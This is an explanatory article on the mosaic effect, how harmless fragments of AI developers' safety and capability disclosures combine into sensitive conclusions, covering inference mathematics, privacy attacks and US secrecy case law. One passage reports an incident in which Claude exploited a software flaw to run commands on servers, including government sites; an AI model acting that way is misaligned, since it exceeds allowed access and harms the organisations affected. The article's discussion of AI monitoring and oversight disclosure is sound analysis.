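# The mosaic effect in the disclosure of AI capability and safety information

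## What is the mosaic effect, and why does it arise with AI safety information?

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that are harmless individually can reveal something sensitive when combined. The name comes from mosaics, in which small tiles together form a picture. Intelligence analysts routinely combine information this way, and US agencies have argued since the 1970s that they may keep seemingly harmless documents secret because an adversary could do the same. Companies that build advanced AI now face a version of this problem. They publish test results, descriptions of safeguards and accounts of what went wrong, largely so that outsiders can judge whether their systems are safe, but some of this information could help a competitor or a criminal who pieces it together.

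The US government has officially defined the term at least twice. In *Open Data Policy*, a 2013 White House memorandum, Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues described the effect mainly as a privacy risk, since a dataset that identifies nobody by itself might identify someone when combined with other data. They also mentioned security, but didn't specify what kind. In the memorandum that replaced it, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, Young (2025) listed national security and law enforcement alongside privacy as interests that combining data could compromise. Both memoranda required agencies to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source" before releasing anything potentially sensitive. This requirement is demanding because nobody can list everything that is already public.

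### An invented example

Suppose an AI company discloses three facts one spring, none of which would worry anyone at the company. Its press office announces that the new data centre holds 50,000 chips. An engineer mentions at a conference that training the latest model took 100 days. At the launch, the company reports that the model scores nine points higher than its predecessor on a well-known test.

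An analyst at a rival firm already knows that the chip is a standard product, and estimates from its data sheet and a few engineering papers that it performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in this kind of work. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the hundred days of training (8.64 million seconds) gives roughly 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about double the analyst's estimate for the previous model. Across the industry, scores on this test have risen by about three points with each doubling of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. The bigger run therefore accounts for three of the nine points. The other six would have taken two more doublings, or four times the compute, and the company did not have the chips for that. The analyst concludes that the company has found an algorithmic insight (a method or design choice that makes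 AI systems better or cheaper to build) worth about as much as a fourfold increase in compute.

The analyst may be wrong, since the company may have trained its model on questions that resemble the test, or bought better data. But even a probable answer is useful to the rival, which now has reason to think there is something to find and a rough idea of how much to spend looking for it.

Every case of the mosaic effect has the same four parts as this one. The fragments are the individual disclosures, here the chip count, the training period and the gain on the test. The assembler is whoever combines them, in this case a rival company, though it could also be an intelligence service, a criminal or an AI system. The third part is what the assembler already knows, which here includes the speed of the chip and the trend across the industry. The last is the sensitive conclusion, in this case the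 fourfold improvement that the disclosing company never announced.

The mosaic effect may disappear if one part of this case changes. A newspaper reader without the background learns nothing from the same three fragments. A rival that hired one of the company's researchers last month also learns nothing, because it already knew about the method. A fragment matters only as much as it raises the chance that the assembler reaches the sensitive conclusion, given what the assembler already knows. This increase is the fragment's marginal contribution. The test score would have contributed very little if the company had announced it but kept quiet about the chips and the schedule. Once those two facts are public, the score is the last piece of information the assembler needs to reach the conclusion.

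Nobody can tell how sensitive a fragment of information is by looking at it alone. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005), the first detailed legal study of the subject, defines the mosaic effect as one in which items "individually of limited or no utility to their possessor" gain significance in combination, making the whole worth more than the sum of its parts. The words "to their possessor" matter because an item's usefulness depends on who holds it and what else they hold. A press officer who approves the release of a chip count knows neither.

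### A fact about inference and an argument for secrecy

The fact that fragments of information can be combined does not by itself mean that someone should withhold them. In *The Mosaic Theory*, an essay on US national security disputes, Jaffer (2010) wrote that the idea is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but becomes controversial when a government uses it to justify withholding information the public would otherwise see, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information citizens would otherwise keep to themselves.

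Jaffer, like many writers, used one name for both the mosaic effect and mosaic theory, but two names are clearer. The mosaic *effect* is the fact that pieces of information can reveal more in combination than they do separately. Mosaic *theory* is the argument that someone may withhold an item because of what it could reveal in combination with others. A company that refuses to disclose a chip count on this ground has to assume that someone has the other pieces or will get them, that the chip count would make a real difference to that person's chances of success, and that the resulting harm outweighs what the public loses by not knowing. Any of these assumptions can be false in a particular case, even though the mosaic effect is real.

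Other branches of US law start from the same fact but reach opposite rules. Securities law forbids trading on material non-public information, which roughly means secrets important enough to sway an investor. Yet an analyst may combine non-public facts that are each immaterial with public ones and trade on the result, even if the full picture is material. A company may unknowingly supply the piece that completes it. This permission has limits. Lawyers for the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam relied on it at his insider trading trial in 2011, and he was sentenced to eleven years. In the law of searches, judges have used aggregation as a reason to restrain the government. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes a case in which a federal appeals court objected to nearly a month of satellite tracking of one man's car because the accumulated journeys gave a full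 picture of his life. The Supreme Court decided the case in 2012 on the narrower ground that attaching the device was a physical intrusion, though Justices Alito and Sotomayor, in separate opinions, supported some version of the mosaic approach. The article argues that if combining information is dangerous enough to justify government secrecy, then the government's own bulk collection of telephone records raises serious privacy concerns. Which rule to adopt therefore depends on who is combining the fragments and whether it is desirable for them to succeed.

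A mosaic also differs from a direct leak, in which one item is sensitive by itself. If an employee leaks a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained system), the recipient has nothing to piece together. The same is true of a memo that describes the fourfold method in the example. A company can identify what it needs to protect from a leak, but a mosaic may contain no single sensitive item, only several items that different people, some of them outside the company, released for different reasons.

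The broader term "information hazard" covers any risk of harm from spreading true information. Detailed instructions for making a dangerous virus are an information hazard even if a single document contains them all. A mosaic can produce an information hazard, as when scattered findings add up to such instructions, but it can also produce a conclusion that makes a company lose its lead and endangers nobody. These categories are not sharply separated, because a chip count is slightly useful on its own, and even stolen weights are useless without the hardware to run them.

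### What AI developers disclose

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish several kinds of safety documents. Anthropic, one of the largest, publishes all the main kinds.

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions it will take once a model has them. Anthropic released the first version of its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026, and Anthropic posted a marked-up copy showing the changes with each one.

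A system card accompanies a new model and reports the results of tests of its abilities and behaviour. In a risk report, the developer argues how likely its models, taken together, are to cause catastrophic harm given the safeguards around them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a system card comes out with every model release and a risk report every three to six months. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, on eight numbered claims. It also includes notes on unreleased models and an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, with subsections on the security of the weights and on "sandboxing", which means confining a model to a closed environment.

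Some of this information is redacted, meaning that it is removed from a document before release. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave two reasons for redacting a passage: it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to readers to justify it. As worded, only the commercial reason involves weighing the benefit to the public.

Readers cannot check an argument whose evidence has been redacted. Developers have tried to address this with outside evaluators, independent bodies that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Evaluators see the sensitive material and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risk. Anthropic's most frequent evaluator appears to be METR, a nonprofit. In early 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6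 (METR, 2026). By October, Anthropic was giving a METR team access much like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The developer may keep some control over what evaluators publish. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's right to disclose matters because in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

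### What the fragments can reveal

Anthropic says it does not share everything publicly because some information could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A conclusion can likewise be sensitive because it helps somebody do harm or because it helps a rival.

A rival wants to know how a company makes its models and how fast it is improving. The relevant fragments are mostly ordinary: the number and type of chips, the power supply of a data centre, the dates of training runs and releases, benchmark scores, prices, research papers, job advertisements and remarks by staff. More revealing versions of the same facts stay inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic, which includes measurements from successive stages of training, the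 compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. With this information, the analyst in the invented example would hardly need to estimate anything.

Someone who wants to do harm might look for a way around a safeguard, a method of attack or a vulnerable target. The fragments useful to them are descriptions of filters and monitoring systems, the rates at which those systems miss bad behaviour, examples of requests that a model wrongly answered, results from tests of a model's hacking or biology skills, and incident reports.

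One such incident report, from October 2026, contains something close to a real mosaic problem. Anthropic described cases in which its model Claude had acted in unintended ways, for instance by exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. This reasoning fits the mosaic effect, although Anthropic did not use the term, because withholding a name does little good if a reader can identify the organisation from the type of website, the nature of the flaw and the date.

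Safety information is especially prone to the mosaic effect because the facts that show whether a system is safe are often the same facts wanted by someone piecing together disclosures. To persuade an outsider that a model cannot yet help build a weapon, a developer has to explain what it tested and how the model scored, which also reveals the model's abilities. To show that a monitoring system works, the developer has to describe what the system is meant to detect and how often it fails. A bare assurance would reveal almost nothing, but it would give a sceptical reader no reason to believe it.

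The documents also accumulate. When a company publishes a system card at every release and a risk report every few months, readers can compare each document with the last, often across successive models. Revisions can also become fragments of the mosaic. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included sections on updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. A company might change a threshold because the old wording was poor or because a model was getting close to it. An outsider who sees only the change cannot tell which, but one who also knows the latest test scores and the likely date of the next release might make a decent guess.

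## How can harmless facts add up to a secret?

Harmless facts can add up to a secret in at least four ways. Two facts may each be useless until someone has both. Several rough estimates may average out to a fairly good one. A published total may let readers work out the one figure that a company left out of its report. A gap or an announcement may show a searcher where to look, even if it gives no details. A precaution against one of these may not prevent the others.

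### Facts that only work together

Suppose a company has tested two models, which its staff call Red and Blue. One passed a safety test and the other failed. The company released one of them and is keeping secret whether it was the one that failed. A research paper mentions that Red failed. Readers who think either model is equally likely to be the public one learn nothing about the secret from this. A month later, an engineer remarks online that the public model used to be called Red. By itself, this remark would also reveal nothing about the secret, but anyone who has read both now knows that the company released the model that failed.

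Information theorists measure this in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between a secret S and a fact A, written I(S; A), is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about S. Let A be which model failed and B which model the company released. The secret depends only on whether the two match, a relation that logicians call "exclusive or" and write S = A XOR B. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) works through this standard case: each fact carries 0 bits about the secret, and the pair carries 1. So

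I(S; A, B) > I(S; A) + I(S; B)

because 1 is greater than 0 + 0. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use the word synergy for information that a combination of sources provides and neither source provides alone. They separate it from redundancy, the information that both sources provide, and from unique information, which only one of them does.

A mosaic can exist even where the inequality fails. Suppose a company used one of three training methods, X, Y or Z, and an outsider considers them equally likely. One fragment reveals whether the method was X, and another reveals whether it was Y. By the arithmetic of an example in Williams and Beer, each fragment carries about 0.92 bits, while the two together carry 1.58 bits, enough to identify the method. The separate amounts add up to 1.84 bits, more than the two fragments carry together, because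 the fragments overlap. Yet if the method was Z, an outsider needs both fragments to establish that. *Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables* (2016) describes subtracting the sum of the parts from the whole as a simple way to approximate synergy. However, overlap between fragments can cancel out what they reveal jointly, so the subtraction can miss it.

In principle, almost any useful release could contribute to a disclosure like this. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) considered a goal the statistician Tore Dalenius had set in 1977, that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. They illustrate the difficulty with the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. Someone who hears only that she is two inches shorter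 than the average Lithuanian woman learns relatively little. If a database then releases average heights by nationality, that person can work out her height.

Dwork and Naor's proof generalises the trick. A useful release teaches people something they could not have guessed, and that something can serve as an encryption key. Someone who knows a secret can encrypt it with this key and circulate the result, which only people with the release can read. Dwork and Naor admit that an adversary with exactly the right side information is "arguably contrived". Their result rules out any guarantee that a useful release will stay harmless whatever else people know, but it gives no reason to think that such side information usually exists.

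### Rough estimates that narrow a range

Most fragments carry some information, but not enough to act on alone. Suppose a rival wants to know how many people at a company are working on an unannounced project. The rival estimates 200 from job advertisements, 300 from the size of a newly leased office, and 450 from the number of researchers who have stopped publishing. Each estimate could be too high or too low by up to a factor of 3, so the middle one alone would put the true number between 100 and 900.

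Estimates like these are about as likely to be double the true number as half of it. Statisticians call such errors log-normal because their logarithms follow a bell curve. It therefore makes sense to combine the estimates by averaging their logarithms and converting back, which gives 300. If the errors are independent, averaging k estimates this way divides the typical error in the logarithm by √k, so an error factor of F shrinks to F<sup>1/√k</sup>. For three estimates this is 3<sup>1/√3</sup>, or about 1.9, and the range narrows to between roughly 160 and 570. A rival that would start a competing project only if this one had at least 150 people could not have decided from one estimate, but it probably can from three.

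The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If all three estimates rest on the same mistaken assumption, such as how many desks the company fits on a floor, averaging them leaves the mistake in place. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on how groups of evaluators reach judgements, gives the variance of an average of k equally correlated errors as

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

where σ² is the variance of a single error and ρ is the correlation between any two. When ρ is 0, the errors average away as k grows. Otherwise the bracket can never fall below ρ. In the example, the combined estimate is good to a factor of 3 raised to the power of the square root of the bracket:

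| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Three estimates | A hundred estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The same paper gives this as an effective number of independent sources, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. By that formula, a hundred estimates with a correlation of 0.5 count as slightly fewer than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already found, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can achieve "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, described how little a further correlated expert usually adds. An assembler cannot easily avoid this problem by asking several AI models, because their errors are correlated too.

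A long list of published fragments is weak evidence that a secret is in danger. Ten news articles that repeat the same leaked staff list provide only one estimate. Even independent estimates of the same quantity add less as they accumulate, because each partly repeats what the others established.

### Subtraction

A company reports that its model averaged 62 over ten tests of dangerous abilities. It publishes nine of the scores, which average 60, and redacts the tenth. The ten scores add up to 620 and the nine published ones add up to 540, so the redacted score is 80.

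Rounding gives only limited protection. If the company had rounded its overall mean to the nearest whole number, the total could be between 615 and 625, and the missing score between 75 and 85. A reader would still know that the model did far better on the hidden test than it typically did on the others.

Readers can also recover redacted information by comparing different releases of the same document. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) reproduces a classified message that William Cockell sent to Colin Powell in 1987. The US government released it twice, with different redactions. One version left in a reference to restructuring Egypt's debts. The other removed Egypt but left in a question about whether the American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. A couple of years earlier, the Washington Post had reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered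 US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Putting these together, Rollings and Oard conclude that the message discussed how debt relief might help secure permission for such ships to use the canal.

With enough totals, subtraction can expose almost everything in a database, even if every total is slightly wrong. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies a database that holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain illness. An attacker asks how many people in various groups have the illness and receives approximate answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) explains the main theorem. If every answer is within αn of the truth and the attacker asks about every possible group, the attacker can work out the secrets of all but 4αn people. If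 the answers are off by up to 5 per cent of n, for example, the attacker can work out at least 80 per cent of the secrets.

Suppose an attacker asks how many people are ill in every possible group drawn from 100 people, and each answer is off by at most 5. The attacker then picks any list of guesses about who is ill that fits every answer to within 5. If this list were wrong about more than 20 people, it would be wrong in the same direction about more than 10 of them, for instance by marking them healthy when they are ill. For that group, the true count and the guessed count would differ by more than 10. But both must be within 5 of the published answer, so they can differ by at most 10. The list is therefore wrong about at most 20 people.

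Nobody can ask about every possible group drawn from 100 people, since there are about 10<sup>30</sup> such groups. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack. The number of random questions it needs grows only in proportion to the number of people, n, but it requires more accurate answers, with errors well below √n. For a million people, this means errors well below 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Researchers have used attacks of this kind against Diffix, a commercial system designed to resist them. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration in 2018, which helped persuade it to adopt stronger protection for the 2020 census.

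### What a gap gives away

An assembler may learn something from the fact that information was withheld, even without recovering the information. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests on a model, of which 10 have worrying results and 90 have ordinary ones. It redacts 8 of the worrying results, along with 9 ordinary ones for unrelated commercial reasons. A reader who knows these rates can infer that a redacted result has an 8 in 17, or 47 per cent, chance of being worrying, up from 10 per cent before the reader saw that it was redacted. The developer can avoid revealing this by redacting according to a rule that ignores the results, but readers then lose more of the ordinary ones.

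The position of a gap can also save a searcher time. Suppose a rival knows of eight places where a competitor might have made an improvement and needs a month to investigate each. On average, it would find the right one after four and a half months. But if the competitor publishes a technical report whose only blacked-out paragraph is under the heading "Data filtering", the rival will probably start there.

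A bare announcement can work in the same way. Suppose a laboratory believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain kind of method exists. Looking for it would cost $20 million, and finding it would be worth $100 million. The expected return is only $10 million, so the laboratory doesn't look. Then a competitor announces that it has such a method but gives no technical details. If the laboratory believes the announcement and expects to find the method once it looks, the search is now worth close to $100 million. Because an announcement can influence rivals in this way even without details, it may be a bluff, and a careful assembler treats it as evidence of uncertain quality.

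### Adding up the losses

Privacy researchers responded to reconstruction attacks by looking for a way to measure how much each release reveals, so that they could limit the total. The best-known result is differential privacy, which applies to procedures that add random noise to their answers. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where e is about 2.718. When ε is small, an observer can hardly tell whether the database contains someone's true record or a different one in its place.

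Under the composition theorem, k releases that each have a privacy loss of ε have a combined loss of at most kε. *Composition Basics* (Steinke, 2022) proves this in a few lines. Because each release uses independent noise, the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one record alters each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so it alters their product by a factor of at most (e<sup>ε</sup>)<sup>k</sup> = e<sup>kε</sup>.

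If each release has an ε of 0.1, an attacker who starts with even odds between two versions of someone's record can reach at most 52.5 per cent confidence after one release. After twenty releases, the losses add up to 2 and the attacker can reach at most 88 per cent. Steinke shows that nobody can improve this bound in the worst case. But the worst case is extremely rare, and anyone who accepts a tiny chance of exceeding the bound can use a smaller one, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. For a thousand releases at 0.1 each, simple addition gives a loss of 100, while accepting a one-in-a-million chance of failure reduces the bound to about 22.

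The theorem is consistent with the case of Red and Blue, where two facts that each revealed nothing alone revealed everything together. Differential privacy measures each release against an observer who may already know anything else, including the other fact. By that standard, the statement that Red failed always carried a privacy loss, because it revealed everything to a reader who knew the public model's code name, even though it revealed nothing to a reader who didn't. The losses add up properly only because each one already accounts for outside knowledge.

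### What carries over to disclosures about AI

Some of these lessons apply to system cards. Making each statement slightly vague does little to protect a secret that many statements bear on. A company that reviews a new document without looking at its earlier ones will miss what the documents reveal together. Reviewers also cannot tell what a document will reveal when combined with facts they have never seen.

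Nobody has a value of ε for a system card, and there is no obvious way to calculate one. Differential privacy requires a random procedure with known probabilities, so that one can calculate how likely the same output would have been if the underlying data had been different. People write system cards using their judgement, and nobody can say how likely they would have been to write the same sentence about a model with slightly different abilities. An exact figure, such as a count of 50,000 chips, has no finite ε if the author would have printed a different number for a different data centre.

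The two fields also protect different things. A census office wants to publish facts about a population while hiding facts about individuals, and noise can do both because one person barely affects a national average. An AI developer often wants to hide the overall fact, such as how capable its next model is or that it has found a better training method. Enough noise to hide that fact would defeat the purpose of publishing. Reconstruction attacks are also a poor fit for AI disclosures, since they need about as many answers as there are secrets, all calculated from the same hidden data, and a system card contains a limited number of scores from tests that measure different things. The average of ten tests is an exception because it gives an exact total with only one unknown score.

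As a result, neither a developer nor a critic who wants more disclosure can calculate whether the developer's next report would take the total loss past a safe limit. Even in its own field, the composition theorem gives only an upper bound on the total loss, because releases that overlap may reveal far less together than their separate losses would suggest.

### The contribution of one more fact

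Even without an ε, people can still ask about a fragment's marginal contribution. If K is everything the assembler already knows and f is the new fragment, this is the difference between two probabilities:

P(the assembler reaches the conclusion, given K and f) − P(the assembler reaches the conclusion, given K).

Dwork and Naor state their theorem in the same form, as the probability that an attacker succeeds with the release and the side information, minus the probability with the side information alone. For prose disclosures, people have to estimate both probabilities, and their estimates may be poor. But to apply the definition, they at least have to compare what the assembler could do with and without the fact.

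The same fact can add nothing or a great deal, depending on what is already public. After the research paper reported that Red had failed, readers still had a 50 per cent chance of guessing the secret. The engineer's remark then raised that chance to 100 per cent. If the engineer had spoken first, the remark would have added nothing, and the paper would have raised the chance from 50 to 100 per cent.

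At the other extreme, an assembler may already be able to infer the secret. Rollings and Oard tested how often this happens, using 4,000 questions whose answers stood in for secrets. Each question came with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, nine treated as already public and one as a document awaiting review. They removed the document's sentences one at a time to see whether a question-answering system could still find the answer. Their best system answered 2,722 of the questions correctly when it had all ten paragraphs. For 639 of these, removing a single sentence prevented the correct answer. For the other 2,083, about three quarters, the system still answered correctly whichever sentence was removed.

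This may have happened because the public paragraphs were enough, because the system already knew the answer, or because two sentences in the reviewed paragraph were each sufficient. The last possibility shows why judging sentences one by one can mislead. If either of two sentences gives away a secret, each has a marginal contribution of zero while the other is present, but removing both would protect the secret. The questions were also trivia with answers in an encyclopedia, so the proportions are weak evidence about real secrets.

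The experiment also showed that which sentences need removing depends on the assembler. Rollings and Oard used one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find sentences whose removal would stop it from answering. Removing those sentences stopped their best system in only 285 of the 639 cases in which a single removal could have worked. A reviewer who tests a document against one assembler may therefore leave in sentences that another could use to infer the secret.

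A release also can't be undone. In Rollings and Oard's experiment, the reviewer could therefore remove sentences only from the unpublished paragraph, even when withdrawing something from the public ones would have been the easiest way to protect the secret. Publishing a fragment can thus do harm later even if it adds nothing today to what readers can infer. Once the company has published that Red failed, it can no longer safely reveal which model it released, even if it later has a good reason to.

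## How did the mosaic theory become a legal ground for secrecy?

US judges first used the mosaic theory to explain why they should not decide what is secret, and only later to let an agency withhold a particular fact. The change took thirteen years and four cases, all involving intelligence agencies. Over roughly the same period, presidents began writing the theory into the rules for classifying documents, which eventually stated it more precisely than any court had.

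### A former officer's manuscript

Victor Marchetti resigned from the CIA in 1969 after almost fourteen years, having served as executive assistant to its deputy director. He then published a spy novel and a critical magazine article, offered another article to Esquire and six other publishers, and sent a publishing house a book outline. In April 1972 the government sued him, relying on the secrecy agreement he had signed when he joined. A trial judge ordered him to submit anything he wrote about the CIA or intelligence, even fiction, thirty days before release, and to publish none of it without the director's permission. Marchetti argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to censor writing in advance.

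In *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld Marchetti's secrecy agreement with the CIA but narrowed the order enforcing it. The CIA could block only classified information that was not already public, and it had to answer his requests to publish within thirty days. If it refused, Marchetti could go to court, but the judge would consider only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, not whether it should have been classified.

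The Fourth Circuit's main reason was constitutional, since it regarded classification as part of the president's power over defence and foreign affairs. It also gave a practical reason, which was that a judge cannot tell how important a fact is without knowing many others. "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a wider view. The court used this point only to settle who should decide what stays secret. It did not find that any fact in Marchetti's writing was dangerous in combination with others.

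One of the three judges, Craven, rejected this part of the ruling. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and required clear and convincing evidence from anyone who challenged it. But he saw no need to bar courts from considering whether it was reasonable, because they could protect reasonable secrets without also protecting "the frivolous and the absurd".

For requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), Congress soon went further than Craven had suggested. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that judges could not question the classification of a properly stamped record, and Congress amended the act the next year to make judges decide for themselves whether an agency had classified a record properly. They could read the record in private to do so. Agencies could no longer use the argument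 from Marchetti to keep judges out of FOIA cases altogether, but they could still use it to persuade judges to defer.

### Intercepted messages

The comparison with a mosaic comes from a lawsuit about surveillance. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had acquired their international messages without warrants. The agency monitored foreign signals in an operation called Minaret. In another, called Shamrock, it obtained copies of telegrams entering and leaving the United States from the companies that carried them. It searched what it collected for names on watchlists, which included about 1,200 Americans over time.

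The plaintiffs wanted the NSA to say whether it had acquired their messages, because they could not win their case without proving that it had. The Secretary of Defense refused and invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security.

The plaintiffs in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) replied that a yes or no on whether the NSA had their messages would reveal nothing about its methods. The D.C. Circuit called this naive. To illustrate its reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a foreign organisation had written to six of the plaintiffs, three over one cable and three over another. If the NSA admitted having the messages to the first three and denied having the rest, the organisation would know which cable to avoid. The court wrote that intelligence gathering had become "more akin to the construction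 of a mosaic" than a cloak-and-dagger affair, because analysts could fit together thousands of innocuous pieces. It quoted the passage from *Marchetti* in support.

The trial judge had accepted the privilege for Minaret but not for Shamrock, because congressional committees had already revealed so much about Shamrock. The D.C. Circuit accepted the privilege for both. In its view, courts owed such claims "utmost deference" and needed to find only a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose secrets. The judges read secret affidavits without the plaintiffs' lawyers present and thought the affidavits supported the government.

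Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, read the same affidavits and accused his colleagues of a "willing suspension of disbelief". He argued that they had not weighed the plaintiffs' need for the evidence or compared the government's prediction with what the public already knew. He also pointed out that under FOIA, a court would scrutinize the government's refusal more closely for a member of the public with no special need for a record than it had for these plaintiffs, who were trying to enforce their constitutional rights.

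Much of this disagreement was about how much one more admission about Shamrock would tell a foreign analyst. The trial judge and Bazelon thought it would tell him very little, while the appeals judges thought it could still be useful to him. Outsiders cannot judge who was right, because the evidence that might settle it is in the secret affidavits.

### Legal bills and research grants

Two years later the same court applied the idea to a FOIA request. Morton Halperin had asked the CIA for its fee agreements with private lawyers and for the lawyers' bills, dated on or after 17 June 1972, the day of the Watergate break-in. The CIA released the records of unclassified legal work but withheld the names of lawyers who had done covert work and what it had paid them.

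The CIA had a fairly detailed case for withholding the lawyers' names. Its officials testified that exposure could endanger the lawyers, discourage other people from working for the agency, and lead hostile intelligence services to the lawyers' other contacts. For withholding the fees, the agency argued that an analyst might infer the size and nature of an operation from the size of the legal bill. In *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the evidence about fees was weaker, but relied on the mosaic theory to compensate. The judges wrote that a piece of intelligence, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, might help to place others even when it was "not of obvious importance in itself". Together with other small leads, a fee could well help to identify a covert transaction.

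In Marchetti, the idea had been a general remark about the limits of judges, but here it filled a gap in the argument for withholding a particular fact. The judges did not ask what the other leads were or whether anyone had them. They also held that a separate law protecting CIA salaries covered the fees, which gave them another ground for the result.

Halperin objected that the predicted harm was speculation. The D.C. Circuit answered that any prediction of harm is speculative to some extent, and that it would be wrong to demand proof of past harm. A CIA official had testified that a competent hostile service could act on such information without drawing attention to itself. This is a good reason not to require proof of past harm, but it doesn't explain why the agency could not have told a judge in private which other pieces of information it was worried about.

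The most important ruling is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *CIA v. Sims*. It concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s that paid for research into controlling human behaviour. Some researchers gave people drugs such as LSD without their knowledge, and at least two people died. In 1977 John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a doctor who directed a public health group, asked the CIA for the grant proposals, the contracts, and the names of the researchers and institutions. The CIA released the proposals and contracts and named the 59 institutions that consented to being identified, but it withheld the names of the other 21 and of all 185 known researchers.

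A 1947 law made the CIA's director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods". The appeals court had decided that a researcher counted as a source only if the CIA had needed to promise confidentiality to get the information. The Supreme Court rejected that limit and held that anyone who provided information the agency needed for its intelligence work was a source. The CIA could therefore withhold all the researchers' names.

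The institutions were a mosaic problem because their names were not protected in themselves. The justices accepted that someone who knew about the project could often deduce who had done a piece of research from where it took place. This inference is much more specific than the one in Halperin because it identifies the fragment, the background knowledge and the protected conclusion. It is also easy to see how someone could make it, for example by looking up a university department.

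However, the justices did not require that kind of detail. They quoted the jigsaw passage from Halperin with approval and wrote that the director's decisions deserved "great deference" because he had to know "the whole picture", which judges did not know. They added that a foreign intelligence service might learn something even from an explanation of why information must stay secret. They also found that the CIA did not have to name the remaining institutions just because it had named 59 of them.

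Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. The CIA had declassified the information long before, as a Department of Justice note pointed out that year, and relied on the 1947 law instead of classification. Marshall objected that a broad reading of that law let the agency avoid the checks on classification, which require officials to follow a published order and allow courts to review whether they did.

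### The rules for classifying a compilation

Most US secrecy rules come from the president rather than from Congress. *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009) traces them to an executive order that Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. In 1982, Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12356 directed officials to consider what damage an item could do by itself or "in the context of other information". In effect, this made the mosaic theory a ground for classification.

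Barack Obama's order, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), has a separate rule for collections, in section 1.7(e). Lawyers call its use classification by compilation. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship, provided that

- the association itself meets the order's standards for classification, and
- the individual items do not already reveal it.

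To meet those standards, the information must be owned, controlled or produced by the US government, or produced for it. It must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence methods. An official with the authority to classify must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. A private company's chip count or test scores do not become classified under this order merely because a foreign rival could use them.

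Obama's order appears to still be in force. Lauren Harper mentions no replacement for it in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). She describes a system that still runs almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception.

In an invented example, an air force has two unclassified lists. The payroll office's list shows which of twelve airfields each maintenance crew works at, and the training office's list shows which crews have passed a course on repairing a certain surveillance drone. An officer merges the lists and finds that all four trained crews work at the same airfield, which suggests that the drones fly from there.

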